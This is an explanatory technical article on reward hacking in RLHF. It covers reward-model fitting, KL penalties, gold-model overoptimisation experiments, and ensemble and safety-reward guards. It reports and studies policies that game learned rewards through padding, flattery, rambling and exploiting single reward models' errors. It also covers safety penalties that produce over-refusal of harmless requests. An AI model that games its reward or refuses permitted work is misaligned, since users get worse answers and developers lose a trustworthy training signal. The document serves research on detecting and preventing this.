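# Reward model ensembles and explicit safety rewards as guards against reward hacking in RLHF

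## How a learned reward gets exploited, and two ways to guard against it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. They then train the language model, called the policy, to give answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF suits tasks such as summarising or giving advice, where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two.

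The weak point of RLHF is the reward model, a neural network trained on a limited number of human choices. It gives high scores to some poor answers, and training moves the policy towards them, which researchers call reward hacking. Two of the proposed guards change the reward itself. One scores every answer with an ensemble of reward models instead of a single model. The other adds a separate reward or penalty for safety. The two guards suit different faults.

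### From comparisons to a score

The usual recipe comes from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI fitted a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the resulting pairs. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. Finally, OpenAI trained policies of up to 175 billion parameters to score highly on the reward model.

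A reward model is itself a language model, with the last layer, which would normally predict the next word, swapped for one that puts out a single number. To get from "A is better than B" to a number, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

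> P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean a coin flip. A lead of 1 means that people choose A about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as likely as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

> loss = −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

A useless reward model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of log 2, about 0.693. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparisons therefore can't reveal an absolute level of quality. OpenAI chose a zero point by setting the average score of the contractors' own example answers to 0.

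The formula also assumes that all labelers have the same preferences, but the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Even a perfect summary of their choices would therefore be a compromise between people who disagree.

### Optimising against the score

The last step could simply maximise the reward model's score, but developers nearly always add a charge for moving too far from the starting model:

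> maximise E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the policy before this stage of training, and E is the average over prompts and over the answers that π writes. The second term is the KL penalty, and its coefficient τ (many papers write β) sets how strong the penalty is. KL divergence measures how far apart the two models are by averaging log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the policy's own answers. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write some answer, the penalty for that answer is τ × log 10, about 2.3τ.

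Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) give two reasons for the penalty in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters more here, because a reward model trained on ordinary summaries will still score very strange ones, but it has no basis for those scores.

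Most of the early systems use proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates what score to expect. PPO makes an answer more likely if it scored above the estimate and less likely if it scored below it, and limits how far any one update can shift these probabilities. The cycle then repeats with new answers. A later method, direct preference optimisation, works from the same objective but updates the policy straight from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

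There is a much simpler way to push on a reward model, and researchers like it for experiments. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the highest-scoring one wins. Nobody retrains anything. The more answers there are to choose from, the further the winners drift from the policy's typical output, and a formula gives the distance:

> KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The distance is measured in nats, meaning that the logarithm is natural. It is 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000, and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The number of samples needed grows very quickly with distance, so best-of-n stays close to the starting policy. PPO can move much further because each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one.

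### When the score and the goal part ways

Training maximises a proxy reward, which differs from the true objective of giving people the answers they want. No one can observe that objective directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as training that shifts the policy towards answers that score higher on the proxy but do worse on the true objective. In chatbots, typical symptoms are padding, flattery and an authoritative tone. These features often accompanied good answers in the comparison data, and they are easier to produce than good answers.

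Overoptimisation is a measurable form of reward hacking in which the proxy reward keeps rising, while a better measure of quality rises at first and then falls.

Stiennon and colleagues observed this exploitation with human judges in 2020. They trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty that limits how far a policy moves from the starting model. People then compared the results with summaries written by the posts' authors. Policies that had moved slightly did better than the starting model, but results got worse as policies moved further, even though the reward model predicted continued improvement. For the policies that had moved furthest, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

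That is fairly direct evidence, but every point on such a curve needs a new round of human labels, so drawing hundreds of curves this way was impractical.

### The gold-model experiments of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human judgements by using a reward model instead. They treated the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the ground truth, or "gold" model, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the winner. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy by best-of-n or PPO, and could score every result with the gold model at almost no cost.

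The gold reward followed the same rough path each time, up and then down. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R(d) for the gain in gold reward. The curves that fitted best were:

> best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)
>
> reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, α determines how steeply the gold reward rises at the start, and β determines how strongly the curve then turns downward. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is lost by d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, it peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and then declines more slowly.

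Gao and colleagues chose both curves because they fit the data, but the evidence for the best-of-n curve is stronger. They chose it after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve implies an infinite slope at d = 0, which cannot be right. They kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

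One riddle in the experiments was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten samples, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which is correct. From a hundred, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000 samples, the proxy picked a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model, which in this literature is a larger reward model, therefore makes mistakes too. Results for single questions are noisy, and the clean curves appear only in averages over many questions.

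Bigger proxies did better. As the proxy grew, β shrank smoothly, and for reinforcement learning α hardly changed, so nearly all the benefit of size was that the gold reward turned down later and more gently. More data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. One such reward model had a loss of 0.686, against 0.693 for random guessing, while 8,000 comparisons brought the loss down to 0.655. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold reward, so the proxy needed new comparisons to improve.

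A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence. It slowed the policy down, so training ended at an earlier point on the same curve, much like stopping the run sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their PPO settings, and they compared only two policy sizes.

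They could not find a neat formula for the effect of data, and one appeared only this year. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They model the problem as picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve using only noisy comparisons. In that model, the achievable gain grows like the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the data, because a larger budget mostly leads to overoptimisation.

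Their measurements agree. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit of peak gold reward against √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, had an R² of 0.992 (1 would be perfect). A fit against log M was nearly as good, at 0.990, while a fit against M reached only 0.571. So it is more certain that the peak rises slowly with M than that it follows √(log M) exactly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning. No policy was trained, and again no humans took part.

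The 2022 set-up became the standard way to test remedies. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) called it the only systematic study of the problem at the time, and rebuilt it with openly available models to test ensembles. The set-up exposes a proxy's mistakes only where the gold model doesn't make the same ones. Gao and colleagues doubted that their results would carry over fully to human labels, because reward models resemble one another.

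### Three faults in a reward

Gao and colleagues asked what kind of error in the proxy makes the gold reward fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent random noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for lucky noise, in proportion to the noise's share of the variance. If the noise and the gold reward are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold reward on average. Such noise slows the rise in gold reward but cannot reverse it. The gold reward falls only if the proxy is systematically wrong on answers unlike its training data. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training comparisons. The reward model may then extrapolate that longer is better without limit, and a policy optimized hard against it will write extremely long answers.

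For choosing a guard, a different question is more useful: would another reward model make the same mistake?

**Errors specific to one reward model.** Two reward models trained on the same data can still differ, because they start from different random weights and process the data in a different order. They mostly agree on ordinary answers. On unusual answers, where the training data do little to determine the score, one model may give a high score by mistake. A policy trained against that model alone will eventually learn to exploit the mistake.

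**Shared errors.** Other mistakes come from the data, or from the pretrained model that all the reward models start from, so a new random start does not remove them. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then checked whether other people and the reward models preferred the edited version. When the edit made the summary longer, people preferred it 88.6% of the time, and reward models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters scored it higher 86.8% and 89.2% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people still preferred it 76.2% of the time, but the two reward models scored it higher only 63.6% and 66.0% of the time. Both models were biased towards longer summaries, despite a fivefold difference in size. Labellers can also introduce a shared error by rewarding what merely looks right. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback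 to appear to grasp a ball.

**Goals the reward leaves out.** A reward model may predict its labels perfectly and still miss something that matters because the labels didn't measure it. When training InstructGPT, for example, OpenAI had its contractors put helpfulness to the user first, even when the user asked for something harmful. In the final evaluation, it had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". As its reward implied, the resulting model followed most instructions, including harmful ones, and wrote far more toxic text than GPT-3 when a prompt called for it. A larger reward model or ten times as many comparisons labeled the same way would have reinforced this behavior.

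A shared error is sometimes hard to distinguish from a missing goal. If labellers never check facts and the reward model therefore gives high scores to confident falsehoods, the problem could be called either. The difference depends on whether the existing labels contain the information needed to correct the reward. If they do, better modelling can help; otherwise, someone has to collect new labels or write a new rule.

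### Which guard is for which fault

Ensembles are meant to guard against errors specific to one reward model. If five reward models make different errors, an answer that exploits one of them should get ordinary scores from the other four, and the disagreement is a warning sign. The combined reward can be an average, or a more cautious score that penalizes answers the models disagree on. This works only if the models err differently. If none of the labels reflect a goal, all five models will leave it out, and their scores won't diverge to reveal the omission.

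Safety rewards are aimed at the missing goal. Developers decide that harmlessness should count, build a separate scorer for it, and add the result to the training reward. In the simplest version the policy maximises

> r(x, y) + w · s(x, y)

where s scores the safety of the answer and w says how much safety counts against everything else. The scorer might be a model that learns from labels about harm (as a penalty, it goes by the name of cost model) or a set of written rules that another language model applies. Either way the reward now contains information that the original comparisons lacked. Random quirks in r remain as exploitable as before, so the two guards are complements and a developer could use both.

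Neither guard directly targets errors that reward models share. A safety reward will catch the unsafe ones, and an ensemble will catch some if its members differ enough. The preference for long summaries is neither unsafe nor specific to one model, so both guards would probably miss it. More direct remedies change the data. Gao and colleagues consider repeatedly collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers and training a new reward model each time. By their formula, splitting a run of length d into k such rounds adds β·d·log k to the final gold reward, on the untested assumption that α and β stay the same from round to round.

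A safety reward is also a proxy. Nobody can fully specify harmlessness, any more than helpfulness, so s is imperfect too, and the policy trains against it just as hard. Refusing is often the easiest way to look safe. If s gives full marks for a refusal, a large enough w will produce a policy that over-refuses, turning down harmless requests as well. Wang and colleagues describe the general problem as compression. When a complex goal is reduced to one number, very different answers get the same score, and training favours whichever is easiest to produce. They add that when the scorer is another AI model, its blind spots become part of the target. A safety scorer can make random errors of its own, share errors with every similar scorer, and miss harms that its designers did not think of.

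## Lowering the reward when reward models disagree: a 2023 simulation

An ensemble gives each answer several scores, which must be combined into a single reward for training the policy. The rule for combining them determines whether disagreement among the reward models lowers that reward. In 2023 Coste and colleagues compared three such rules in what they describe as the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimisation in language models. Their results were very favourable, more so than those a Google team soon obtained with human preference data.

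### Three rules for combining scores

Suppose k reward models give an answer the scores R₁ to R_k. The three rules are:

> mean: R = (1/k) · Σ Rᵢ
>
> minimum: R = the lowest of R₁, …, R_k
>
> weighted score: R = mean − λ · variance, where variance = (1/k) · Σ (Rᵢ − mean)²

Coste and colleagues call the minimum "worst-case optimisation" and the weighted score "uncertainty-weighted optimisation". The coefficient λ sets the price of disagreement.

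In an invented example, an ensemble of five reward models scores three answers. All five models give answer A about 1. Answer B exploits a flaw in one model, which gives it 5.0, while the other four give it about 0.5. Answer C is good, and four models score it highly, but the fifth wrongly gives it a low score.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Weighted score (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
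| A | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| B | 5.0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 3.24 | −0.22 |
| C | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 0.3 | 1.66 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 1.43 |

B has a higher mean score than A (1.4 versus 1.0), although four of the five models score B lower than any model scores A. Averaging divides one model's mistake by five but does not remove it. Raising one score by 5 points increases the policy's reward as much as raising all five by 1 point, and exploiting one model's errors may well be easier than writing a better answer. Coste and colleagues therefore don't count the mean as a conservative rule.

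Taking the minimum excludes B's 5.0, and A wins by 0.8 to 0.4. Under this rule, an answer gets too high a reward only if all five members overrate it. The weighted score is also higher for A (0.99) than for B (−0.22), because B's one extreme score inflates the variance.

The weighted score does leave room for small exploits. If four members agree on an answer and the fifth overrates it by e, the mean rises by e/5 and the variance by 4e²/25, so the combined reward changes by

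> e/5 − λ · 4e²/25

With λ = 0.5, the change is positive as long as e is below 2.5, and the policy can gain at most 0.125, at e = 1.25. Beyond 2.5 the exploit loses reward, as it does for B, where e is 4.5.

The minimum can be too cautious. It ranks answer C below A because of one model's mistake, while the weighted score keeps C ahead. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum can hurt performance in this way. Its advantage is that it has no λ to tune.

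The rules are more closely related than they look. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula:

> R = −β · log[(1/k) · Σ exp(−Rᵢ/β)]

The formula shifts weight towards the lower-scoring members to minimise the score, with a penalty of β for each nat of KL divergence from equal weights. If β is very large, the weights stay equal and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. For values of β in between, if the scores follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to the weighted score with λ = 1/(2β).

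Five scores like B's are far from normally distributed. With β = 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, the exact formula gives A 0.99 and B 0.72. B still loses, but by much less than under the weighted score, which puts B below the lowest of its own five scores. Hahami and colleagues point out that no reweighting of the members could produce such a low value. B should lose anyway, but a good answer that one member scores far higher than the others do would suffer the same excessive penalty. Hahami and colleagues also calculate that a variance estimated from five scores has a relative error of about 71%, so the penalty on any single answer is imprecise.

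All of this assumes that the members' scores are on a common scale, which ordinary reward model training does not ensure. The loss does not fix each model's zero point, so one member's scores could all be ten points lower than the others'. That member would then set the minimum for every answer, and the ensemble would act like a single model. The offset would also dominate the variance. In *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward uncertainty, researchers at ETH Zurich add a term to the loss that pulls each member's scores towards zero. They call this a crucial step that practitioners often overlook.

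### The simulated labellers

Coste and colleagues simulated RLHF with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy from Pythia, a publicly available family of language models. The proxy reward models came from the same family and had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter gold model came from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating RLHF, whose developers had trained the model on human preferences.

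After initial training on 10,000 example answers, the policy wrote two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model picked the better one. In one version of the experiment, the proxies trained on these labels unchanged. In the other, Coste and colleagues first flipped a random 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

Each ensemble normally had five members, trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds. The seed determined the starting weights of the small scoring layer on top of the pretrained network and the order of the training data. Coste and colleagues preferred to train every member on all the data rather than give each a different portion, since less data makes each member worse. The members therefore differ very little, and the ensemble can only help with mistakes that vary with the seed.

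When Coste and colleagues optimised against each of the five 44-million-parameter reward models separately, some led to overoptimisation and others didn't, and the loss on held-out comparisons did not predict which. The model with the highest loss did not lead to overoptimisation, while others with lower losses did. A developer with only the test results could not have picked out the safe model, which is a good practical reason for using several, apart from the question of how to combine them.

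### Best-of-n results

Best-of-n sampling went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With clean labels and 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average for a single reward model. With 25% of the labels flipped, the improvement was up to about 75%. The minimum and the weighted score showed no overoptimisation with either clean or noisy labels. The mean overoptimised with noisy labels, as expected, because one reward model that scores a response too highly can still raise the average.

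These percentages depend on where the gold scale has its zero, so win rates are easier to interpret. For each prompt, Coste and colleagues compared the gold scores of the answers chosen with an ensemble and with each single model. With noisy labels, where the average score rose by about 75%, the ensembles won only 57.8% of these comparisons using the mean, 58.3% using the minimum and 58.2% using the weighted score. The mean therefore won almost as often as the cautious rules, even though its gold score had started to fall.

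The ensemble still helped with larger reward models and with more training data. When each reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy, the weighted score had a win rate of 73.8% against single models of the same size, and the mean had a win rate of 72.3%. With 7 million parameters, the win rates were 61.3% and 57.7%.

The best-of-n test, however, applied fairly weak optimisation pressure. Coste and colleagues found overoptimisation hard to produce with clean labels within their sampling limit, so they used the noisy labels to produce it. Applying more pressure would have taken more computing time, and generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts already took about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors.

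### PPO results

PPO optimised much harder than best-of-n. Most runs reached KL divergences of up to 150, though Coste and colleagues calculated the distance differently, so this isn't directly comparable with the 8.4 nats for best-of-n. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the weighted score reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it, and they finished with higher gold scores than the other methods.

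Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 did prevent it, with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the gold score suffered because so strong a penalty also limited real improvements. The mean fell in between, getting its best final score with noisy labels at 0.1. At every penalty strength Coste and colleagues tried, the two cautious rules matched or beat the average single model. In a run of 10,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best.

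The stronger claim, that overoptimisation disappears under PPO, therefore applies to a cautious rule combined with a KL penalty. With the ensemble, a much weaker penalty was enough. In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty had acted much like stopping training early, and a weaker penalty leaves the policy more room to improve.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the five members during training. When the policy trained on the mean, the variance started low and nearly tripled with clean labels. With noisy labels, it started much higher and grew to about 2.5 times its initial value. Under the weighted score, with λ = 0.1, it grew by only about 20% in the noisy case. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving towards answers that some members scored far higher than others did, as it would if it were exploiting individual members' mistakes.

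The flat variance under the weighted score is weaker evidence, because that policy is trained partly to reduce variance. A policy can keep disagreement low by writing good answers or answers that all five members score incorrectly in the same way. Only the gold score distinguishes these cases, and here it stayed high.

Neither the ensemble size nor λ needed careful tuning. Going from three members to four brought a noticeable gain, but a fifth usually added little, and most reasonable values of λ worked. Hahami and colleagues give the formula λ = 1/(2β) and, for simplicity, take β to be the KL coefficient. A coefficient of 0.01 would then give λ = 50, a hundred times the value that worked best in best-of-n. They acknowledge that β and the KL coefficient play different roles and needn't be equal, and on this evidence it would be unwise to use the formula as a default without testing it.

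In one sample, the policies were asked for the closest airport to Seattle. The policy trained with PPO on a single reward model answered Seattle-Tacoma, then repeatedly said that it was a major hub and a popular destination. The policies trained on the minimum and the weighted score stopped much sooner, but the minimum policy put the airport about 43 miles away, and the weighted-score policy put it 70 miles east of the city. It is roughly a dozen miles south. The ensembles reduced the rambling but didn't prevent the factual errors. Small reward models probably can't check a distance, so five of them won't disagree about a wrong one.

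### From the simulation to real training

A gold model is a convenient labeller, but its labels are unusually predictable. It is a neural network fitted to human preferences, and the proxies trained on its labels are neural networks of much the same kind. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that such models label more consistently than people do. The random label flips add noise to the simulation but don't make the labels much more like human ones, because random flips favour no particular kind of answer, whereas people can share a preference for long or confident answers.

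The simulation therefore contains many errors that ensembles handle well, but probably too few of the errors shared by all members, which ensembles handle poorly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that disagreement alone cannot reveal these shared errors. It adds that noise in the stand-in for true quality complicates measuring them outside a simulation, because that noise looks exactly like a shared error.

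Math problems are one way to test a penalty without a gold model, because an answer is either correct or not. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a similar penalty on best-of-n sampling with a 3-billion-parameter language model. They used one reward model and subtracted from its score λ times an estimate of how unusual each answer was. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and used its prediction error on each answer as the estimate.

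On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the reward model alone reached 79.3% accuracy at its best sample size, then fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512. So lowering the reward where the score is uncertain can help even when answers are judged on whether they are correct. The penalty helped less on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks outside the small network's training data. Accuracy fell from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty, and from 17.3% to 1.7% with the reward model alone. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the least unusual answer did best, at 22.1% with 512 samples. The reward model was so poor on these tasks that discounting its uncertain scores was not enough to correct it.

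The mean has done worse on the same kind of test. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve GSM8K problems with the average verdict of four language models as its reward. One of the four was the model being trained, and the other three came from different developers. Averaging smoothed the training reward, but accuracy improved only at first, then declined while the reward kept rising. The four evaluators differed far more than five seeds of one reward model, yet averaging their verdicts did not stop the policy from exploiting them. The experiment did not directly test the minimum or the weighted score, which might have done better.

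Model size is less of a concern than it was in 2023, though the later results are mixed. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in gold reward with OPT, another model family. The policy and reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. An ensemble of three again did better than a single reward model.

Dai and colleagues used larger models, with a 7-billion-parameter policy, proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters and a gold model of 8 billion. They tested the minimum and the weighted score, each with four members, as baselines for their own method, and most of the baselines still overoptimised. The proxies' poor accuracy on unfamiliar answers may explain this. When answers written during training were compared with the starting model's answers, the proxy picked the same winner as the gold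 model 75.9% of the time if the new answers contained only word choices that were plausible given the proxy's training data. If they contained others, the figure was 58.1%, not far above guessing. Dai and colleagues suspect that all four members of an ensemble may overrate the same unfamiliar answers.

That does not flatly contradict the 2023 results, since Coste and colleagues also saw overoptimisation under PPO until they added a KL penalty. But it suggests that an ensemble alone is not enough to prevent overoptimisation. The quality of the reward models also matters a great deal. In the *RewardUQ* comparison, no method of estimating uncertainty was best in every case, and the largest differences came from the size of the underlying model and whether it had already been trained as a reward model. The comparison did not include policy training, so it shows which uncertainty estimates are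 more accurate but not how much a policy would gain from them.

Another limit of the 2023 simulation is that its reward models never changed. Coste and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, then trained the policy against the ensemble for thousands of steps, as it drifted further from the answers the reward models had learned from. They asked whether ensembles would bring similar gains when developers keep retraining the reward models on fresh comparisons, but left the question open.

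In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied repeated retraining with the same gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. They ran four rounds, each with fresh comparisons on 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. After retraining, it stayed positive even at high divergence, but the gains shrank after the third round and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarting the policy from its original state worked best.

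Averaging the reward models from all the rounds did not do significantly better than using the latest one. Taking either the mean or the minimum of their rewards worked considerably better with larger reward models, and by the fourth round both came close to pooling all the data. Fresh data therefore looks like the better first investment for a developer who can afford new labels. But these ensembles combined one reward model from each round, including old ones that had not been trained on the current policy's answers. The experiment did not train several reward models on the same up-to-date comparisons and penalise their disagreement, so it only partly answers the question from 2023.

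## Ensembles tested on human preferences at Google

In the 2023 simulation, every member of an ensemble started from the same pretrained language model, and another model supplied the labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) instead trained reward models on human judgements and built some of their ensembles from language models they had pretrained separately. These ensembles beat single reward models in most comparisons, but policies still learned to exploit them.

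### Why shared pretraining was a worry

The idea of pretraining the members separately came from an earlier failure. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) wanted to reduce the amount of human labelling needed. A human label should improve the reward models more when they disagree about a comparison than when they all predict the label correctly. Gleave and Irving therefore used an ensemble to select which comparisons to train on, a technique called active learning.

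The ensemble's members were copies of one DeepMind language model with 417 million parameters. Each copy had its own randomly initialized final layer, and for each copy a coin flip decided whether a given comparison counted double or not at all. The researchers used the ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons from the human judgements of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Choosing the comparisons on which the members disagreed most worked no better than choosing at random.

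To test how well disagreement among ensemble members predicts error, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained new ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions, so they knew the exact size of the ensembles' errors. Disagreement predicted error poorly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with three members and at best 0.36 with 42, and even the higher correlation explains only about 13% of the variance.

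They suspected that the ensemble members made similar errors because they shared a pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to what the language model has already learned, but this also keeps the members alike. They suggested pretraining several language models instead. Their experiments covered only summarisation and did not include training a policy against the ensembles. Disagreement between members might still have been a better warning on the strange answers that an optimised policy produces.

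### Twenty-five reward models per task and size

Eisenstein and colleagues acted on the suggestion by pretraining five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). Each copy had a different random seed, which determined its starting weights and its sample of web text, since no run covered the whole text collection. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size, or 225 in all.

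They used these to form two kinds of ensemble, each with five members. The members of a pretrain ensemble come from five different pretraining runs. The members of a fine-tune ensemble all come from one pretraining run and differ only in their fine-tuning seed, as in the 2023 simulation.

The experiments covered three tasks. TL;DR used the same human comparisons of Reddit summaries as Gleave and Irving. Helpfulness used about 44,000 human comparisons of replies from a digital assistant, half for the reward models and half for the policy. In XSum/NLI, the policy had to write a short summary of a BBC news article, and the article had to support everything in the summary. The reward models for this task learned from labelled pairs of texts whether one text follows from the other, so they measured factual consistency, not preference.

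People labeled the preference data, but the two judges of the final policies were both automatic. The first was a still larger T5 reward model, XXL, fine-tuned on the same data. It matched human preferences on 79.5% of held-out TL;DR comparisons, against 71.4% for the average XL model. On Helpfulness its lead was much smaller, 71.5% to 69.2%. Eisenstein and colleagues worried that its errors would resemble those of the smaller models, so they also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google language model that had not been trained on the preference data, to pick the better of two answers. They sampled eight verdicts for each order of the answers and took the majority.

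The researchers had to put the reward models' scores on a common zero before combining them. A reward model's offset can vary from prompt to prompt, so subtracting each model's overall average would not be enough. Suppose that on some prompt three reward models have offsets of −5, 0 and +5, and each model's scores for the answers differ by only a point or two. The median score then always comes from the model with offset 0, and the minimum from the model with offset −5. On another prompt, different models may have the middle and lowest offsets.

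A mean has no such trouble when it ranks answers to one prompt, because the offsets raise or lower all of them equally. For the other rules, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty to the loss:

> η · (r(x, winner) + r(x, loser))²

With η = 0.01, the penalty pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero. For example, scores of 7 and 9 would move to about −1 and 1, with the same gap between them. The XSum/NLI models needed no correction because they learned from labels on single examples and their scores already had an absolute meaning.

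### Equal accuracy, different choices

The 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. For example, the XL models for TL;DR had a mean accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed more when choosing among answers written by a policy. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification. The training data and the usual accuracy test don't determine how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, so equally accurate models can behave differently on them.

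To measure it, Eisenstein and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of n answers and then had the other reward models score the winner. These are the average scores on TL;DR with n = 64:

| Size | Typical answer | Winner, scored by the model that picked it | Winner, scored by models from the same pretraining run | Winner, scored by models from other pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
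| Base | 0.60 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| Large | 0.79 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| XL | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

A noisy reward model overestimates the responses it picks as best, because random error helped raise their scores. Other reward models should therefore score those responses lower. At XL size, the picked responses score 2.21 above a typical response under the model that picked them. The gain is 89% as large under models from the same pretraining run, but only 76% as large under models from other runs. So reward models that share a pretraining run share some errors, which a fine-tune ensemble will tend to miss. The gap between the two groups did not close as model size increased.

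Given the same 64 summaries, two XL reward models from the same pretraining run also chose the same summary as best only 43% of the time, and two from different runs 26% of the time. This is weaker evidence of error, because accurate reward models can also disagree about summaries of nearly equal quality. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy with PPO and sampled new summaries every 2,000 steps, the correlation between the reward models' rankings fell as training went on. It fell most with a weak KL penalty and for reward models from different pretraining runs.

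Later work supports the emphasis on pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". The underlying language models favored the same words as the reward models built on them, and the difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data. However, Gemma and Llama differ in much more than a random seed.

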